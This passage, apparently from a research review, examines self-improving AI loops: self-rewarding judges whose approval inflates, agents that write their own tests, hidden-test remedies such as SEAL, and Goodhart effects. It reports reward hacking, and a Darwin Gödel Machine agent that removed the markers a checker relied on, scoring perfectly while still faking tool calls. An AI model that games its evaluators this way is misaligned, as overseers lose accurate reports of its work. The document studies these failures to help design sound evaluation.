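| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the result. GPT-4 did not score the training answers, but it may share the trained judge's bias toward long ones.

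Three of the researchers also judged the answers themselves. For 50 requests, they compared each round's answer with a baseline answer, without knowing which was which. The later rounds won more often, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This supports the claim that the answers became more appealing, although the sample was small and people may also favour longer answers. Scores fell slightly on the two tests in the table that have fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change on tests like these, because their training requests had little to do with the skills tested.

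The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by only 3 points during the loop. It had risen from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the human-based grading examples before the loop began. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* starts from the concern that a judge that does not improve will stop being useful, or that the writer will learn to exploit its mistakes. It adds a meta-judge, which compares two of the judge's verdicts on the same answer and picks the better one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct serves as writer, judge and meta-judge. It is trained as a writer on the preferred answers and as a judge on the preferred verdicts.

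Each of the four rounds used 5,000 requests, with seven answers per request and 11 verdicts per answer, or about 385,000 verdicts per round. To keep answers from getting longer, the method used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer length hardly changed. Self-rewarding training with the same length rule, but without the meta-judge, reached 35.5%.

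The judge improved less clearly. After the final round, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs of answers, compared with 56.0% for the original model, a difference of fewer than three pairs. In another test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 evaluated its choices. Agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but training without a meta-judge raised it almost as much, to 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds.

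The meta-judge meanwhile developed biases of its own. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time before the first round of training and 98% of the time after it. When two verdicts gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 48% of the time before that round and 88% after. Training on these preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though the same original model wrote all the answers. The higher scores therefore came from a more generous judge rather than from better answers, and they left less room at the top of the scale to tell good answers apart. The experiment trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the meta-judge's position bias hindered further progress in the third.

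All three benchmarks of the model's answers used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 is somewhat independent of the judge that guided training, but these benchmarks cannot show whether the two judges share a bias. The gains were also small in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check independently. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise says that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

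### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou tested this kind of training on GSM8K, where each problem has one correct numerical answer. In every round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 1, given the problem, the answer and its reasoning, but no answer key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 passed, and DPO trained the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones.

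For the audit, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against an answer key that neither the writer nor the judge received. He also turned off the model's extended reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

Each run had two rounds, and Zhou repeated it with three random seeds. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.016 between seeds. The share of correct answers was 0.209 before training and 0.202 after. Someone who trusted the judge would have concluded that almost all the model's answers were now correct, when about four out of five were still wrong. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy roughly flat.

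The pass rate combines two kinds of acceptance:

pass rate = A × t + (1 − A) × f

where A is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Before training, t was 0.96 and f was 0.65, so the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.96 + 0.791 × 0.65 ≈ 0.72. In the seed with the smallest effect, training left t almost unchanged and raised f to 0.91. The judge had almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

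Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model grade wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Length does not explain the change, because the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training. Those later answers were neatly presented but contained arithmetic mistakes.

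In another control, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO in general.

### When the gap is large

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is

pass rate − A = (1 − A) × f − A × (1 − t)

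The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy, A, can never exceed 1 − A, because the judge can inflate the pass rate only by accepting wrong answers, and those make up 1 − A of the total. In the main experiment the limit was about 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. When the model reasoned step by step on a related set of problems, it solved 84% of them, so the limit was 0.16. The gap after training was 0.09 in a single run. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered well, the judge's pass rate was slightly lower than the true accuracy.

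The rise to 0.94 therefore comes from a deliberately difficult case. The mechanism matters most for an agent that is near the limit of its ability and still makes many mistakes. Self-improvement loops often involve such agents, since an agent that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain.

The outcome can also depend on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with five seeds, using Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy was flat in all five. A researcher who ran the loop once could have concluded that this model was not affected.

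### Asking other judges

An obvious remedy is to use a different judge, or several. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
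| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the seed with the smallest effect. On average over three seeds, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Self-preference cannot fully explain this, because Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did, both before and after training.

Requiring a panel of judges to agree works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 0.5³, or 12.5%. But all three tend to accept the answers that look plausible, so the panel accepts (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5%. If training makes all the wrong answers look plausible, the panel accepts 0.9³, or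 about 73%.

Zhou proves a general version of this for panels in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Such a panel cannot reject answers that all its judges find convincing under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer. The proof does not cover panels with a member that checks something other than plausibility, such as a program that runs the agent's code.

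Rewarding the model only when all three judges on the panel accepted an answer made the problem worse. The panel's rate of false acceptance rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three seeds. Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. The model's accuracy did not change, but it had learned a kind of error that persuades judges in general.

### Making the judge answer first

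Zhou next told the judge to work out the solution itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. He then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the agent's, and an answer passed only if the two matched. On the same 128 problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the agent's answer throughout.

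A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. If it reaches its answer independently, this cannot happen more often than it gets such problems wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing the agent's answer, so its false acceptance rate should be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

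Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer anchored the judge, drawing its own reasoning towards that answer. The judge that answered first probably also benefited from having more room to reason. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its reply and had to give its scores before its explanation. The judge that answered first got 97% of the problems right, although the same model had solved only about 20% when it wrote answers without extended reasoning. The practical remedy is to make the judge solve the problem properly and then decide by a simple comparison of the two answers.

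The procedure also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play runs with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. The new reward prevented false progress, but the agent's accuracy stayed flat.

The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. Zhou showed this on 120 programming problems, for which Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs each. The test involved no training. A judge picked the program it judged best, and hidden tests showed whether that program worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was its own judge, the gap between its approval rate and the success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program to choose from to 59 with 16. The success rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

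When the judges had to commit to a solution of their own first, the results with 16 programs depended on the judge's size:

| Judge | Gap when scoring directly | Gap when solving first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs with them did not help. Qwen3-14B did no better than the 8B model, with a gap of 23 points when it solved the problem first.

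Self-improvement makes this requirement harder to meet. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems because Zhou had limited only the writer's reasoning. When an agent with no such limit judges its own work, it may fail as a judge on the same problems it failed as a writer, perhaps with the same wrong answer. The method also needs an answer that a program can compare exactly. Two good reports on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge cannot assess a report by checking whether it matches its own.

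### How an audit inherits the judge's bias

Chen and colleagues describe what happens when the final audit has a bias in common with the judge that guided the loop. They split the development error e(c) into a systematic bias b(c) and random noise ε(c), so that the development score becomes

r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c)

where u(c) is again the true performance of system c. The audit score is

u(c) + λ × b(c) + ξ(c)

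where ξ(c) is the audit's own noise, which averages zero for every system that the loop could select. The coefficient λ is the share of the judge's bias that the audit has too. It is 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way.

To find the audited gain, we subtract the starting system's audit score from the final system's. The noise disappears on average, which leaves

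expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected growth in b

Suppose an agent's true performance is 50% both before and after a long run, but during the run it has learned to sound more confident. The judge gives confident output higher scores than it deserves, so its overestimate has grown from 4 points to 24, and the development score rises by 20 points. An audit on new tasks, using a different judge with half this bias, will on average show a gain of 10 points, even though the true gain is zero. Adding more tasks would make the 10 points look more certain, because it would reduce the noise without affecting the bias.

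Only growth in the bias inflates the audited gain. If the judge had overestimated the agent by 24 points throughout, the audited gain would be correct. But a loop that promotes the candidates with the highest r will tend to favor a high b as well as a high u. Chen and colleagues add that if λ is not negative, no change lowers the bias, and each accepted change raises it by at least δ, then the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. With λ = 0.6, ten accepted changes that each add half a point of bias would produce 3 points of false gain.

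Zhou's experiment gives an idea of how large λ can be. True accuracy fell by 0.7 points in the seed with the smallest effect, while the training judge's pass rate rose by 20 points. The acceptance rates of the other judges allow us to calculate what each would have reported as an auditor:

| Auditor | Apparent gain | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.7 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 points | 0.26 |
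| Panel of three, all must accept | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.1 points | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.2 points | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 points | 0.96 |

Here λ is the growth in the auditor's overestimate divided by the growth in the training judge's overestimate. Judges from other families shared less of the training judge's bias than the larger Qwen models did, but every judge's scores indicated progress where there was none. The panel was a worse auditor than Llama alone because it included the training judge and Gemma. These values apply to one agent and one kind of task, and the same judges may share more or less bias in other settings.

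Most researchers who use a model judge have no answer key with which to calculate λ, but disagreement between different kinds of grader can still be a warning. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, a system in which one model acts as agent, judge and optimiser. Scores from other model judges rose, but scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. One of those outside judges had also written the system's practice tasks.

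### When a model judge is still worth using

Without model judges, open-ended work often can't be evaluated on a large scale. Chen and colleagues' sample has 25 studies that include such work. One used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, and 15 combined several kinds of grader. The other five reported no audit beyond the development tasks.

People can evaluate open-ended work carefully with enough money and time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether it is at least as good. This is practical for an occasional audit, but hardly for a loop in which every candidate must be evaluated.

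A model judge can do the routine scoring if researchers check it against something more reliable, such as executable tests for code. For a medical summary, they could use the verdicts of several doctors and measure how often the doctors agree. MedRSI, another system in Chen and colleagues' sample, checks its judge of clinical consequences against reference verdicts that experts have settled, then keeps the judge fixed during the run.

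The check has to include outputs that the agent produced after optimisation, because a judge's error rates can change even when the judge does not. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate gives an estimate of true accuracy from the judge's verdicts:

A = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a researcher had measured t and f before training in Zhou's experiment and assumed they would stay the same. In the seed with the smallest effect, the pass rate after training was 0.918, so the researcher would have estimated the accuracy as (0.918 − 0.651) / 0.313, or 85%, when it was actually 20%. Measuring t and f again after training would have corrected the estimate, but it would also have shown that the judge was no longer much use. With t and f only 0.059 apart, an error of 1 point in the pass rate changes the estimated accuracy by 17 points.

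It may then be better to estimate accuracy directly from the checked outputs. If experts grade a random sample of 100 final answers and find 20 correct, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. That is too imprecise to choose between similar candidates, but more than enough to show that a claimed accuracy of 94% is wrong.

Researchers should also report the audit's results without the agent's own judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose loop also changes its judges, produced a system for writing mathematical proofs. That system appeared to beat a baseline designed by people, but only when its own judge was on the panel. Without that judge, Chen and colleagues found that the system scored 4.03 and the baseline scored 4.08.

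### Measuring Claude's share of AI research

The same questions arise when a company uses its models to measure how much of the company's research AI has taken over. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

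The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. It based the measurement on Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models made the ratings.

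If the rater gave Claude too much credit by a constant amount, that would affect the level of the index more than its rise. The rise would be misleading if the excess credit grew. This might happen if newer agents described their work more fully and the rater treated fuller documentation as evidence of more leadership. Choosing between AL3 and AL4 also takes judgment, so a modest shift in how the rater interprets "close direction" could move many tasks from one level to the other.

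Such a shift would have to be very large to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% by itself. Training in Zhou's experiment also directly rewarded the judge's approval, whereas the published description of the index does not suggest that Anthropic trains Claude to score well on it. The index is better evidence that Claude's role has grown than of the exact share.

People who know the projects could test the ratings by classifying a random sample of tasks from February and August, without seeing the model's ratings or the dates. If the model overrated Claude's role by the same amount in both months, the measured rise would still be accurate. Outsiders may eventually be able to do this test too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems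 and data comparable to that of its employees.

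## When the agent writes its own tests or changes its evaluator

In the cases so far, the agent changed while its tests or judge mostly stayed the same. Some loops change both. In 14 of the studies Chen and colleagues sampled, the system changes its own evaluator, and 8 of those studies report no fixed outside reference for the changes. Scores from different rounds of such a loop are not on the same scale, so a rising score may come from a better agent, easier tests or both.

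### Two rounds under different tests

Suppose a coding agent maintains a program and its tests. In round 1 there are 20 tests, 10 for ordinary inputs and 10 for difficult ones, and the program passes 9 of the ordinary tests and 3 of the difficult ones. In round 2 the agent rewrites the program and adds 20 more tests for ordinary inputs, because those are easy to write. The new program passes 27 of the 30 ordinary tests, as the old one would have, but only 1 of the 10 difficult ones.

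| | Round 1 tests | Round 2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| New program | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The loop records 60% in round 1 and 70% in round 2, a gain of 10 points, although the new program is worse on both sets of tests. If V₁ and V₂ are the pass rates on the two sets, the recorded gain splits into two parts:

V₂(new) − V₁(old) = [V₂(new) − V₂(old)] + [V₂(old) − V₁(old)]

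Changing the program lowered the score by 5 points (the first bracket), and changing the tests raised it by 15 points (the second). The agent did not delete or loosen any tests, and it may not have intended to mislead anyone.

Running the old program on the new tests would have revealed the decline. However, this comparison does not help if the tests miss something important. An agent that misunderstands a task may well build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests.

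### Programs that play Atari games

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each model started with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, it saw the current code and the test results, and could then rewrite the program and the tests. To measure true performance, the researchers ran each final program on 30 games the model never saw. In these games, the simulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

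Seven models each worked on programs for five games, with nothing to stop a bad edit from replacing a good program. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In 15 of them, it played worse than a program that chooses its actions at random.

In Pong, GPT-5.5 gave its program a perfect score of 1.00, but the program actually lost every point, for a true score of −21.0, the lowest possible. Random play scores −20.7 because it occasionally wins a point. Five of the other six models also ended at −21.0.

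Some models never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, its program passed nearly all of the tests the model had written.

The models could not have known exactly how the hidden games would behave, so even careful tests might have overrated a program. Some of the gap may therefore come from the change in conditions rather than from who wrote the tests.

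### How much the agent's own evidence can decide

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that relies only on what the agent can see, such as its code, its tests and their results. Such a rule can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability that it rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the probability that it accepts a candidate that is worse. Then

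α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well the evidence separates harmless candidates from harmful ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event in the evidence, such as "all tests pass". The limit follows because acceptance is also an event that depends on the evidence. Its probability is 1 − α for a harmless candidate and β for a harmful one, so the difference, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed TV.

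Suppose that 95% of harmless candidates pass all the agent's tests, and so do 85% of harmful ones. If the acceptance rule uses only whether all tests passed, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' results is 0.10. The share of harmless candidates rejected and the share of harmful ones accepted must then add up to at least 90%, so they cannot both be below 45%. Accepting every candidate that passes would reject 5% of the harmless candidates and accept 85% of the harmful ones. Rejecting every candidate would let no harm through but would also block every improvement.

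If 90% of harmless candidates and 20% of harmful ones pass an outside test, using it would reduce the error rates to 10% for harmless candidates and 20% for harmful ones. An outside test is useful only insofar as it separates the two groups, and Guo and colleagues point out that the agent's own evidence may sometimes separate them too. Studying the same evidence more carefully cannot overcome the limit, but writing better tests can because it changes the evidence.

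### A hidden test that returns one bit

Their remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden games, which differ from both the agent's tests and the final evaluation.
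3. If the candidate scores clearly lower, the harness restores the previous program together with its tests. Otherwise it keeps the new versions of both.
4. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted its candidate.

If the incumbent scores b and the candidate scores c on the hidden games, the harness accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a fraction of the incumbent's score. With δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, for example, a candidate needs at least 18 to replace an incumbent that scores 20. The allowance keeps the harness from rejecting candidates over small random differences, but losses can add up because each candidate only has to come close to its predecessor. Ten successive losses of 10% would take the score from 20 to 7. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far would limit this decline.

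A single bit per round gives the agent little information it could use to tailor its program to the hidden games. The statistical promotion rules described earlier restrict feedback for the same reason, but SEAL does not calculate the probability of a false promotion.

### Six conditions on Breakout

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with five alternatives:

- **No check:** every candidate replaces the incumbent.
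- **Stricter tests:** the agent may change its tests only in ways that strengthen them.
- **Trivial baseline:** the candidate must beat a trivial program on the agent's tests.
- **Own tests decide:** the agent's tests determine whether the harness keeps the candidate or restores the previous version.
- **SEAL:** the hidden games decide.
- **Scores revealed:** the hidden games decide, but the agent also sees the scores.

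These are the true scores of the final programs, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | No check | Stricter tests | Trivial baseline | Own tests decide | SEAL | Scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
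| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The two restrictions on the agent's tests did not help overall. For four of the six models, each restriction led to lower scores than having no check. A test can become stricter about something that hardly matters in the game, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while playing much worse than the incumbent.

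SEAL beat the unprotected loop with all six models. If SEAL made no difference, one of the two would win with all six about 3% of the time. The size of the gain is much less certain, because scores varied widely between runs. With Doubao, they spanned 52 points across the three SEAL runs and 36 points across the unprotected runs.

The evidence for keeping the scores secret is also weaker than the table suggests. On average, SEAL scored 6.1 points higher when the agent did not see the scores, but the difference falls to 2.9 points without Doubao. For five of the six models, checking against the hidden games led to better programs than no check, even when the agent saw the scores.

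The number of candidates was not the same in every condition, so some of SEAL's advantage could come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates:

| | No check | Own tests decide | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss from the peak | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The unprotected loop found programs nearly as good as the other loops did, but it did not keep them. Letting the agent's own tests decide whether to keep each new version gave about four fifths of SEAL's gain, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from restoring the old version and little from the outside test on hidden games. In the larger comparison, the same rule did no better on average than having no check. These results are hard to reconcile, and the smaller comparison has no measure of variation between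 runs, so it is still uncertain how much the outside test adds to rollback.

On three other games, final scores were higher with SEAL than with no check in 9 of 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and lower in 1. In Pong, GPT-5.5's score rose from −21 to −6, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's stayed at −21. A check that only blocks bad edits cannot improve the score of a model that never finds a good program.

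The loop can also accept a worse program because it scores higher on the hidden games. In one SEAL run on Breakout, the second accepted candidate raised the score on the hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, but true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The harness then rejected 19 candidates in a row, which prevented further losses but left the loop with the weaker program.

Atari games suit this method because a program can play many of them quickly and the score is unambiguous. Software with a good hidden test suite has the same advantage. A research report or a customer conversation has no comparable score, and using a model as the judge would bring back the biases described in the previous section.

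### Replacing the judge on purpose

Designers may also change the evaluator deliberately, because a fixed judge may become useless once the agent has learned to satisfy it. This happened when a model trained on its own approval of mathematics answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves its judges along with its agents. No benchmark can automatically score a newly written scientific paper or proof, so the judges score it. The loop first tests the judges against a fixed reference set of existing papers with human accept-or-reject decisions and existing proofs with human grades.

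The judge stays fixed within each period of the search, so all scores from the same period are comparable. During the period, the loop also produces new versions of the judge and tests them on the reference. When the period ends, the version that scores best on the reference becomes the judge for the next period, but the current judge stays if there is a tie.

The loop compares judges using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. A judge that is right on 8 of 10 reference items gets 53%, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets 73%. This makes it harder for a judge to win because of a few lucky results. If every estimate is within η of the judge's accuracy on the whole reference set, a new judge can be at most 2η less accurate on that set than the one it replaces.

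When the loop switches to a new judge, it erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers and proofs and rescores them only when the search returns to them. The periods between judge changes double in length, so even if the loop rescored everything at every change, the total would be at most twice the search's evaluation budget.

An experiment that removed parts of the design shows why scores from different judges should not be compared. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 validation papers but agreed with only 78% of the reference human decisions. In the full system, the reviewer accepted 90% of the papers and agreed with 95% of the human decisions (plus or minus about 10 points). Ranking the two runs by how many papers their reviewers accepted would have put the run with the less accurate reviewer first.

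Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a reviewer's preference for papers written by AI. One reviewer from a comparison run with fixed evaluators accepted 45% of human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones. In the full system, each time a new reviewer replaced an old one, the loop collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the system's own writers. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer.

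An evaluator should accept AI-written and human-written papers at the same rate only if they are equally good. No human reviewer read the AI-written papers, so nobody knows whether they are. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a fixed reference makes the evaluators comparable again, but not the outputs they grade.

### Results with and without the system's own judge

A panel of four reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer from the comparison run. The panel included the system's own reviewer, but without it the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the gain is nearly the same. However, all four reviewers ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may share preferences. Their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers also ranged from 5% to 86%. The panel's results are therefore better evidence that reviewers of this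 kind preferred the best writer than that its papers were good.

The proof-writing system, by contrast, scored higher than its baseline only when its own judge was on the grading panel. Three graders scored proofs of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The baseline was a procedure that people had designed specifically for such problems.

| | Evolved system | Human-designed baseline |
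|---|---|---|
| Average score, all three graders | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Average score, without the system's own grader | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Full marks from the system's own grader | 60% | 55% |
| Full marks from the other two graders | 40% and 45% | 55% and 55% |

The graders all gave full marks to the same number of the baseline's proofs. For the evolved system, its own grader gave full marks to 12 of the 20 proofs, while the others gave them to 8 and 9. Its own grader may have scored the proofs too highly, because the proof writer had evolved to satisfy that grader. But that grader was the most accurate of those tested on the human-graded reference proofs, so its higher count may be correct. Experts could settle this by grading the evolved system's proofs.

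With only 20 problems, neither difference in average score is convincing. The standard error of each panel average is about 0.4 points, which is probably too low because it treats the three grades of each proof as separate results. The evidence supports a rough tie with the baseline, which is still notable for a system with no human-written procedure specific to Olympiad problems.

Programming results are easier to interpret because executable tests provide the final score, so a code reviewer's opinion cannot inflate it. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the agent that evolved along with a code reviewer passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search without a changing reviewer. There were only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks.

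### An agent that defeated the check

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judges under fixed rules. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, an agent changed something the evaluation depended on, against its instructions. Zhang and colleagues wanted the loop to stop the language model from claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't. For example, the model would write out results for a test run that never happened.

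The agent's code added markers to the record of every real tool call. A separate program then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ran from 0 to 2. One agent scored 1.67 by partly reducing this fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to its code, because it had removed the markers. This left the program with nothing to find, although the fault remained.

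Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents because this kind of exploit was more common when agents could see the program. Hiding it did not prevent the exploit, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. SEAL avoids this weakness by keeping the hidden games and the scoring outside the agent's control.

The researchers found the problem by using the archive's history of code changes to trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. A comment in the code described that edit as a change to a more structured format for the records. The edit could have passed for routine tidying, and the agent may have meant it that way.

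A long run may produce hundreds of edits, so restoring the original measuring code and scoring the agent again is more practical than reading them all. As in the example with two sets of tests, this separates the effect of the new agent from the effect of the new measurement. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to document every change to an evaluator, including the reason for it, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference.

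## How a benchmark stops measuring ability once it becomes the target

A benchmark score can become misleading even if nobody tampers with the tests or the judge. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep changes unrelated to the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

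### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, explains four mechanisms behind the law that Manheim and Garrabrant described in 2018. A self-improvement loop can run into all of them:

- Regressional Goodhart happens because the score is an imperfect guide to ability, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. The winner's curse is an example.
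- Extremal Goodhart happens when the score and the ability go together over the usual range, but the loop pushes the agent outside it. One more validation step may help a workflow, while twenty can make it reject valid actions.
- Causal Goodhart happens when something else produces both the score and the ability, and the loop raises the score without it. Well-informed answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer does not make it better informed.
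- Adversarial Goodhart happens when the agent manipulates the measurement, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers that revealed invented tool calls.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes something close to the extremal kind in a simulated kitchen, where coding agents rewrote a robot's skills over 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as within reach if it lay inside a sphere around the base of the arm. The skill for approaching objects came to park the robot exactly at that limit. In hundreds of the recorded successes, the target was within a millimetre of the sphere's surface, and the grasps that followed could not reach their objects.

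Wang does not consider this adversarial, because the agent did what it was told and the evaluator was wrong. The robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but it never completed the fridge task. The sphere was only one of several causes. Another was a vision system that could find shelves but not identify the top one. People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about twice the number of skill changes the loop accepted.

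### Curves that rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in AI. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model to represent the true goal and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both reward models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

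With reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, the change in the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, it peaks at d = 4.5 and is back to its starting value by d = 12.2. Someone watching only the proxy's score would not see this decline. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gave a similar curve, d × (α − βd), with different constants.

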